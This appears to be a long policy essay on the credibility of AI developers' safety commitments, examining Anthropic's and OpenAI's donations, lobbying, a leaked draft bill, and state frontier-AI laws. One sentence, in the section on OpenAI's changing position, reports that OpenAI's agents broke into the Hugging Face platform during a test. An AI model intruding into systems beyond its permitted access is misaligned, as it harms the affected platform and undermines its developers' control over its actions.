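Citation Needed lists the five as Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000), Nicholas Joseph ($250,000) and Adam Jermyn ($5,000). With Amodei's gift, the total is about $3.15 million. All five gave between 8 and 22 June, roughly the last two weeks before the New York primary, so they probably had Bores in mind.

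Anthropic employees also gave directly to candidates, and are the most significant source of such gifts to campaigns that favour stricter AI rules, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. These gifts don't look centrally directed, because employees gave to rival candidates in the same race. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Transformer's tracker lists 18 gifts totalling $63,000 to Mallory McMorrow and 11 totalling $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed.

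Some of the giving seems to have had little to do with safety. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) found that Michelle Valentine, the wife of Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, began donating to Republicans in April, during the company's dispute with the Trump administration. The couple had reportedly told people they wanted to build relationships in Washington. That is an ordinary reason to donate, and it has no bearing on whether Anthropic will hold back a dangerous model.

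Anthropic also has a PAC, AnthroPAC, which registered with the FEC on 3 April to support candidates from both parties (Oramas, 2026, *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*). Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each. Because the contribution limits are low and the PAC supports both parties, it is unlikely to reveal much about Anthropic's intentions.

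### What the gifts cost Anthropic

The $40 million is a costly signal only if it would have been more expensive for a company that planned to break its promises. The payment is the same for any company, so any difference has to come from the laws the money might help to pass.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's $40 million in gifts makes a strict safety law 5 percentage points more likely. The law would cost a developer that breaks its safety promises $1 billion in delayed releases, and would cost one that keeps them nothing extra. Giving therefore costs the promise-breaker $90 million, including an expected loss of $50 million from the law, and costs the promise-keeper only $40 million. If a reputation for safety brings in $60 million of business, only the promise-keeper gains by giving, so the gifts are good evidence that a developer will keep its promises. If the reputation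 is worth $100 million, both gain, and the gifts are no evidence either way.

Anthropic has warned investors that the rules it wants could "increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth relative to competitors, and that its political activity could provoke a backlash. The warnings appear in the prospectus it filed in October for its planned share listing, which Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. They don't prove that Anthropic expects heavy losses, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a company can also be sued for misleading investors, which makes the prospectus somewhat more reliable than a blog post.

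Some of the backlash has already happened, although not mainly because of the gifts. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cancelled a $200 million contract because, according to Oramas, Anthropic restricted the use of its Claude models in autonomous weapons. That episode may be better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than the donations, because the company lost a contract worth five times as much as the two gifts combined rather than abandon a limit it had set. However, that limit applied to a customer, not to Anthropic's own releases. Relations with the White House had improved by October, when President Trump said he liked Amodei, so the political damage may not have lasted.

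The case against treating the gifts as costly is mostly that they are small relative to the donors' wealth. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing for a record-breaking share listing. According to Shultz, Forbes estimates Tom Brown's fortune alone at $15.5 billion, and $40 million is about a quarter of one percent of that.

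Anthropic may also profit from the reputation the gifts bring. Lansing argues that talking loudly about safety risks is good publicity because it makes Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public. For a company about to sell shares, a better reputation could easily repay $40 million in gifts. On balance, the gifts are a weak signal of Anthropic's commitment to safety, and their value as a signal depends mostly on the strictness of the laws it is seeking.

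### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse Anthropic of making the gifts for regulatory capture rather than safety. Regulatory capture means shaping rules that are supposed to restrain an industry so that they benefit its leading companies. A $10 million compliance bill would hardly affect Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could be harder on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Others worry about the effect on developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

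Anthropic answered the charge when it announced the first gift, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. This is a good answer as far as start-ups are concerned, because a law that exempts small developers can't easily be used to crush them.

This answer is less complete for other parts of Anthropic's programme. Both announcements call for tighter export controls on chips, and the July one also calls for action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Both policies have serious national security arguments behind them, but they would also hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, so a company indifferent to safety might fund advocacy for them too.

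Companies can also influence regulation by advising candidates. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is setting up a programme for the 2028 election. It wants serious candidates in both parties to understand "the case for governing [AI] well". Candidates with few technical advisers may be grateful for the help, but they will then be relying partly on Anthropic to learn how to regulate the company.

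None of this makes Anthropic less likely to obey the laws it supports. But, as with DuPont, support for a profitable rule is poor evidence of what a company will do when safety is expensive. Anthropic's position on provisions that could really hurt it is better evidence, and the most important of these provisions is a government power to block its models.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated in private

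On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft was genuine and said it represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

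Many safety advocates were appalled by the draft, which they compared with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Two of the most detailed accounts of the draft are *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The table compares the draft's terms with the policies in Anthropic's two donation announcements.

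| Donation announcements | Draft bill |
|---|---|
| Oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Overrides state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights |
| Independent evaluation, and governments able to verify safety claims | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the developer may pay them |
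| A way for governments to slow or block dangerous models | Commerce must persuade a federal court, and no other agency may suspend a model |
| A robust security programme | Security provisions that Hashim considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act |

The draft falls furthest short on the blocking power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public.

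Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make models harder to block than they are under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI raised a different objection, about the evaluators. He predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would bar developers from making payment depend on an audit's result, but auditors who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework had asked for a "qualified" evaluator, but that requirement would add little assurance if evaluators certify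 themselves.

Preemption is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws. But the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With those state laws overridden too, only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is a strange proposal from a company that had just argued, in July, that AI was advancing too fast for the rules it had favoured in February.

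Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation, and that the thresholds for damage and deaths came from existing California law. He said that the government's power to block a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it.

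The worry that the government could abuse a power to take models down is reasonable. Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the draft's harshest critics, accepts that the government's takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model earlier in 2026 was improvised and damaging. A developer that fully meant to keep its promises might want a judge to review a hostile administration's order before it takes effect. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. That would protect companies against a long unjustified ban, though not against a short one.

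Cimino's point about compromise is less persuasive. A negotiator who wants strict rules usually starts by asking for more than they expect to get. The public supported stronger proposals, and a stronger bipartisan bill was already in the House, but Anthropic still offered something weaker.

Amodei gave another explanation on 7 December. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that staff had gone beyond their task by writing a complete document, and that its preemption language was too broad. Amodei had not read the draft, which makes it less likely that the chief executive was deliberately trying to weaken regulation, and said that Anthropic's position had not changed. But it also means that Anthropic's chief executive did not read the company's proposal on when the government may stop a dangerous model before staff sent it to Congress.

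Anthropic may have influenced other legislation that autumn besides the draft. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That would count against the company if it found the bill too strict, but in its favour if it found the bill too weak.

Anthropic has kept asking for federal rules since the leak. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again called for regulation of all frontier developers, and that the response outside the company was unenthusiastic. This persistence is mildly encouraging, but the text of the next draft will be much better evidence than another letter.

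### Anthropic under the three tests

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are consistent with what the company promised, since the group campaigns for outside checks on developers. Suppose 40% of companies that will keep their promises would make such gifts, as would 20% of companies that will break them. An outsider who put the chance that Anthropic will keep its word at 50% should then raise that estimate to 67%. If publicity and market position would lead 30% of the companies that break their promises to give, rather than 20%, the estimate rises only to 57%, which seems closer to the truth for a company of Anthropic's size.

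The draft bill was Anthropic's own lobbying, so it should be considered separately from the gifts. It did not contradict the company's promises, and it would have required outside evaluation by law. But it would have made it hard for anyone else to intervene if Anthropic released a model that its safety framework should have stopped. An outsider who had judged Anthropic's commitments more credible because of the gifts should reverse at least some of that increase.

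The spending can fairly be attributed to Anthropic, more clearly than in OpenAI's case. The $40 million came from Anthropic's treasury, and the company's federal affairs team circulated the bill. Amodei's $1 million can also be attributed to Anthropic, for the same reason that Greg Brockman's $25 million can be attributed to OpenAI. Other employees' gifts are weaker evidence about the company, as they were at OpenAI.

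Public First's choice of candidates is harder to attribute to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that committees linked to Public First have supported the Republican senator Pete Ricketts and the Democratic House candidate Brian Poindexter, among others. Anthropic isn't responsible for these choices if Brockman isn't responsible for every race that Leading the Future entered.

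Anthropic announced both gifts itself, although it could legally have given to a 501(c)(4) anonymously, and it deserves credit for that. It was slower to disclose the terms, and for two months it benefited from a false impression that it could have corrected in one sentence. The draft bill was also confidential. It asked for less than the company had been asking for in public, and voters learned this only because someone gave the text to Politico. Companies often share legislative text in confidence, and the secrecy would matter little if the draft had matched Anthropic's public position.

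## Do developers oppose laws that would require what they have promised?

A donation to a political network gives only a rough idea of the donor's view of any one law. Companies are more precise when they write to legislators or testify at hearings, because they have to name the bill and usually say what they dislike about it. Outsiders can compare those statements directly with the companies' promises.

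Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have tried to turn parts of developers' voluntary safety frameworks into law. Developers have rarely objected to the central duty to write a safety framework and follow it. They and their trade associations have mostly objected to audits, fines, lawsuits and states regulating frontier AI at all.

### What the bills require

California's SB 1047, from 2024, was the strictest of these bills. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical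 harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk.

SB 1047 would also have required an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out the most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

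SB 53, which became law in 2025, is much less demanding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that they write themselves, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. New York later amended the act, and both it and Illinois's SB 315 now closely resemble SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

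Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 requires a developer to hire an independent auditor to check that it is following its own framework. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that the audits don't begin until 2028.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have worked quite differently. It offered developers protection from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published safety documents.

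Developers had already promised much of this in the White House and Seoul pledges, including running the tests, publishing frameworks and holding back models that were too dangerous. SB 1047's supporters cited these promises in arguing for the bill, and *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* pointed out that many leading developers were already running similar tests. But the companies had not promised to report incidents to a state agency, pay fines or let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable. They also made no joint promise of independent audits until the White House accord of September 2026.

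| Measure | What it adds to existing promises | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | State enforcement, compulsory audits, large fines | Against | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Google, Meta and the Chamber of Progress against; Elon Musk in favour |
| SB 53 (California, law since 2025) | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines up to $1 million | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance | For | CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet against unless amended |
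| RAISE Act (New York, law since 2025) | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Industry opposition removed an early audit duty |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, stalled 2026) | Protection from lawsuits over catastrophes | For, then disowned the protection | Against | — |
| SB 315 (Illinois, law since 2026) | Compulsory independent audits | For | For | NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress against |
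| Federal preemption | Removes state duties | For, and since 2026 with mandatory federal rules | Against, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Google for |

### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is the best case to examine, because the company had already promised something very similar to the bill's strictest requirement.

In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was rated medium or lower. The ratings ran from low to critical and covered areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that could help someone with basic scientific training create a biological weapon would have been rated high risk, so OpenAI would have had to withhold it.

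The matching clause in California's *SB 1047* would have banned developers from making a model available to the public or to customers "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

These two rules differ. OpenAI's framework let the company decide for itself whether a model was too dangerous and change the test, while under the bill the attorney general could have sued if OpenAI got the answer wrong. The bill also covered some models that other people had adapted from the original. A developer that intended to keep its promise could reasonably have worried about both differences, and about how a court would interpret the word "unreasonable".

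OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter from Jason Kwon to the bill's author, raises none of these worries. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the provisions but thought frontier AI should be a federal matter. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, that states would compete with them for scarce staff, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The letter mentions the safety protocols and the state board that would have overseen them only to argue that California should not be the government in charge.

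Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety bill, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress* reports that he also said the bill only asked large developers to do what they had "already committed to doing".

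Kwon cited OpenAI's voluntary commitments as one reason the bill was unnecessary, writing that they reinforced the company's existing practices and helped to formalise safety efforts across the industry. This closely resembles the strategy Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett described, in which firms volunteer enough to make a law seem not worth the trouble. This doesn't show that OpenAI made the promises for that purpose. But once a company has used a promise to argue against a law, outsiders have more reason to ask whether it will keep the promise if the law is defeated.

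A company that sincerely objects to a duty only because a state would impose it should support the same duty in a federal law. Kwon's letter named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would give congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another would widen researchers' access to computing, and the third would fund AI education. As Kwon described them, none would require a developer to test a model or hold one back. In August 2024, then, OpenAI was opposing a state bill that would require what it had promised, without supporting a federal equivalent.

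Anthropic also had doubts about SB 1047, but it objected to particular clauses. It asked legislators to drop most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This could reflect either an honest objection to a clumsy law or skilful bargaining by a reluctant company, but a company that only wanted to kill the bill would have had little reason to say anything good about it in the final weeks.

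### Who asked for SB 53 to be weaker?

The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists more than a dozen changes made late in the process "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the definition of a critical incident, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers give the state confidential summaries of risks from models used inside the company instead of publishing them.

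The public record makes it hard to tell which developers wanted these changes. Anthropic is the only large developer on the committee's list of supporters and opponents, which does not include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI. Three associations jointly wrote the most detailed objections: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta.

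The associations did not oppose the duty to publish and follow a framework, but they opposed several smaller duties, such as sending the state a quarterly summary of internal risks and explaining redactions in published documents. They thought existing law protected whistleblowers well enough. They also asked legislators to clarify that a developer isn't responsible for a model that someone else has substantially modified, which seems fair.

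The associations also objected that SB 53 was too narrow because it exempted small companies. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, and they thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown this. An expert group convened by Newsom had made a similar point. The objection was reasonable, but it also suited the associations, because covering start-ups would have created many new opponents of the bill.

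The associations' complaint about fines is more useful as evidence. They called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Fines should matter much less to a company that intends to follow its framework than to one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first company has a 5% chance of being fined by mistake and the second has a 60% chance of being fined for a real violation. Cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million would then save the first company $450,000 on average and the second $5.4 million. If the law also punished harmless paperwork errors, the first company's chance of a fine might be 40%, and the cut would save it $3.6 million on average.

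An objection to fines counts against a company's credibility mainly when the law already exempts honest mistakes. SB 53 does this to some extent, since it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But even a $10 million fine is small for these companies, and they may care more about the embarrassment of a public penalty.

Anthropic argued the opposite in its letter supporting SB 53, saying that the law would formalise what several developers already did and that without it they could "face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. Five months later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, giving competition as a reason. Its prediction was correct, but SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change, because the law lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

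### OpenAI's European alternative

OpenAI took a less direct approach to SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat some developers as already complying with California's rules (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Developers would qualify by signing either the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act or a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government.

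The European part of this request has some merit. The code's safety chapter requires much the same work as SB 53, and a company gains little by writing two versions of the same document. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the code. Meta had refused, saying that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty, even though Meta already had its own safety framework.

Lehane's letter said that either route should be enough, but the federal one would have been a large loophole. A developer could make a testing agreement with CAISI without promising to publish a framework or follow one. A company could therefore have chosen this easier route, and California could not have fined it for ignoring its own framework.

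In SB 53, California's legislators addressed the sensible complaint about duplicated paperwork. The state may let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it is at least as strict and deals with catastrophic risk. This can reduce duplication without lowering the standard, so companies have less reason to say that they oppose only the duplication.

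### The Illinois liability shield

Lehane's proposal reappeared in Illinois six months later, with a much bigger benefit for developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer must have published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

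The bill also let a developer qualify by agreeing to follow the European code or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency, the two routes Lehane had suggested to Newsom. Normally a developer had to have followed its protocol before releasing the model. On a plain reading, a developer that used one of these routes would have had to write a protocol but not prove that it had followed it.

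In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies are usually liable for very dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University found the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

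Support for SB 3444's liability protection is the hardest position in the table to reconcile with a sincere safety promise. A developer that intends to keep its promises might still oppose an audit requirement because auditors are inexperienced, or a state law because it prefers a federal one. Protection from liability, however, reduces the legal risk of breaking a promise and does nothing to help a company keep it. The best argument for it is that a developer could do everything right and still face ruinous lawsuits over something a criminal did with its model. But a narrower bill could have protected developers that took reasonable care without also protecting careless ones, as SB 3444 would have done unless they were reckless.

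### OpenAI changes its position

In May 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published the testimony. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the liability provision for support.

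The text of the bill makes that explanation difficult to accept. SB 3444 makes publishing a safety protocol a condition of the liability protection rather than a separate requirement, so without that protection the bill would have required almost nothing. According to Transformer, its sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI", and a company is less likely to overlook the main purpose of its own bill than a clause in someone else's.

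At the same time, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic also supported. Transformer reported that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed compulsory outside audits in a state bill, and the company said it would do all it could to get the bill enacted. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that on 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to the committee that assigns bills. SB 315 became law in July.

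OpenAI continued to support regulation. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, it asked California for stricter rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 1 November, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a campaign in Congress for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems, which Lehane called "speed limits".

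OpenAI now also argues for state laws. A spokesperson told Munis that the company hoped they would "inform a national framework". Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism": if several large states pass nearly the same law, developers face something close to a national standard, and Congress can later copy a law that has worked. This is a good argument, but quite different from Kwon's 2024 argument that state action would fragment national policy.

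Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, gives a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI will accept regulation by any level of government as long as the company helps write the rules. OpenAI's next federal proposal will help show whether this is right. Illinois requires audits and California does not, so a company using state laws as a model has to choose between them. OpenAI could ask Congress for Illinois's audits, the strongest version of the model. But if it asks for California's version and preemption of the rest, it will be using the model to get rid of the audits it endorsed.

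### Does a changed position restore credibility?

An endorsement is more informative if a company gives it before the idea becomes popular. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 2024, when the industry was fighting compulsory audits, 40% of companies that keep their promises and 10% of those that break them would have endorsed the audits. An outsider who thought a company 50% likely to keep its promises should then have raised that estimate to 80% if the company endorsed audits. By May 2026 the public was more worried about AI, and perhaps 80% of the companies that keep their promises and 60% of those that break them would have endorsed audits. An endorsement would then raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to only 57%.

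OpenAI's endorsement deserves somewhat more credit than Leading the Future's because it came while the bill could still have failed, whereas Leading the Future's came after the Illinois legislature had passed it. Still, OpenAI's support was only a moderate concession. Amendments made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law and protected developers' proprietary information, according to the Daily Herald, which lists Anthropic among those whose concerns legislators addressed. OpenAI had wanted protection from lawsuits in April, and the bill it endorsed in May did not expose it to many new ones.

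Transformer left open whether OpenAI had come to appreciate the danger or whether Lehane was "simply reading the room". Responsiveness to public opinion has some value when a promise is voluntary. Only outside pressure makes a company keep such a promise, so a company that ignores pressure would be more worrying than one that gives in to it. But pressure works only when people can see what the company is doing. Reporters could read SB 3444 and object to it, but they usually can't see a company decide to skip a test the week before a release.

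The new Illinois law is a better reason for confidence than OpenAI's change of position, because once the audits begin, OpenAI will have to let an outside auditor check its compliance, whatever its reasons for the change. OpenAI helped to pass the law, and observers can give it credit for that without knowing its motives.

### The argument over audits

NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed to SB 315 because it required audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. The associations said this requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards.

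This objection described the state of AI auditing fairly, but it was a weaker reason to oppose the bill. The audits would not begin until 2028, and a firm deadline gives people a reason to train as auditors and write standards. And the auditor's main task would be to check whether a developer followed its own framework, which is easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

In September, four months after the Illinois vote, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess companies' controls. Both companies belong to CCIA, so they voluntarily promised something their own association had just tried to keep out of a law.

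The most natural explanation is that Google and Meta don't mind audits as long as they can choose the auditor, set the terms and stop when they like. They could have endorsed SB 315 themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It's also possible that the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the vote and the accord, changed minds, or that CCIA took a position some of its members disliked. If CCIA opposes compulsory audits in the next bill as well, the promise in the accord will deserve much less trust.

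Microsoft is harder to judge. It did not sign the accord, and it leaves a lot of its state lobbying to associations. One opponent of SB 53, which the California committee lists as the "Business Software Association", is probably BSA, a trade body that Microsoft helped to found. This is too little evidence to show what Microsoft thinks of any particular duty.

### The campaigns for federal preemption

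Federal preemption could cancel all of these state duties at once, so a company's position on it can matter more than its position on any single bill. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in a policy proposal. Nguyen's *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* described this as a demand for "freedom from state laws". Google, in its own submission, asked the government to preempt state rules on frontier models.

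That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it publicly, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Its supporters kept trying, helped by the advertising campaign that Leading the Future's network paid for. In June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would have combined some preemption of state laws with new rules on child safety and deepfakes, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

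Child safety rules may be worth having, but they don't require a developer to test its models for biological weapons risks. A company that supported such a package would have been asking Congress to replace the only legal duty to keep its safety promises with rules on a different subject.

The usual argument for preemption, that companies could not follow fifty different state laws, is less convincing now that California, New York and Illinois have adopted similar definitions and thresholds. It was a reasonable fear in 2024, when nobody knew what states would do. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a common regulatory model. The laws still differ in some requirements, such as audits and deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest version everywhere.

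The campaign may also have produced more state regulation. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation spent a year obstructing federal rules, and that Illinois acted while the federal government did nothing. If so, allies who preferred no national law hurt the developers that wanted a single one.

Supporting federal preemption of state AI laws is consistent with a developer's promise only if the federal law requires what the developer promised. OpenAI met that condition in principle when it began asking for mandatory federal safeguards. Anthropic had stated the condition clearly, but then circulated a draft bill that many safety advocates thought did not meet it.

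### Federal lobbying totals

The federal lobbying totals that newspapers report every quarter are poor evidence of whether developers oppose laws that would require what they have promised. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $4.1 million, Microsoft $2.6 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to figures that Tech Oversight took from the campaign group Issue One. X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025, spent $190,000.

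Anthropic and OpenAI are catching up with the big technology companies in lobbying spending. Both set records in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and again in the second, when Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Meta still spent the most among the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise in AI companies' lobbying to the prospect of stricter regulation.

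Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. This count is useful for judging the companies' access to lawmakers, but it offers little evidence of whether they oppose laws that would require what they promised. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI, although it had asked for stricter rules over most of that period. Meta's and Alphabet's totals also include lobbying on advertising, privacy and competition law.

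### Meta's state super PACs

Meta has argued publicly over particular safety bills less than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has set aside more of its own money for state elections. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing The New York Times, reports that Meta allocated $65 million to help elect state officials friendly to AI, with $45 million going to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states, and $20 million to a committee for California.

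Meta had spent little of the money by the middle of the year. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker built from federal and state filings, described both of these committees as dormant on 22 June. It counted $1.9 million in spending by Meta's groups, about 3% of the $65 million. Most of the spending was a $1.37 million gift in February to Forge the Future, which works on state races in Texas.

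In Illinois, the group Making Our Tomorrow reported spending about $286,000 on advertising and voter contact in four races in the two weeks before the March primary. Roughly $70,000 a race is too little for the results to show much about what voters think of AI. The spending also didn't buy much influence over safety law, since the legislature passed SB 315 about two months later.

The money companies have not spent may matter more than the money they have. A state legislator considering an AI bill knows that Meta could put several million dollars into the next primary, which is a worry even if Meta spends nothing. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, a deterrent like this lets a company avoid regulation with weaker voluntary measures.

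Meta had made a fairly strong promise in the framework it published in February 2025. It said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk level if it could not reduce the danger, and would not release one that reached the level below. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. SB 53 and SB 315 would hold Meta to much of this, as long as it left the framework unchanged.

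The filings name Meta as the source of the super PAC money, but the money's purpose is less certain. A candidate who is "friendly to AI" could oppose safety audits, but could also just want more data centres or dislike a bill on children's use of social media. Such a bill probably threatens Meta's business more than SB 53 does. The donations are therefore only modest evidence against the credibility of Meta's framework. Meta's membership of an association that fought SB 315 is more specific evidence, even though it cost Meta far less.

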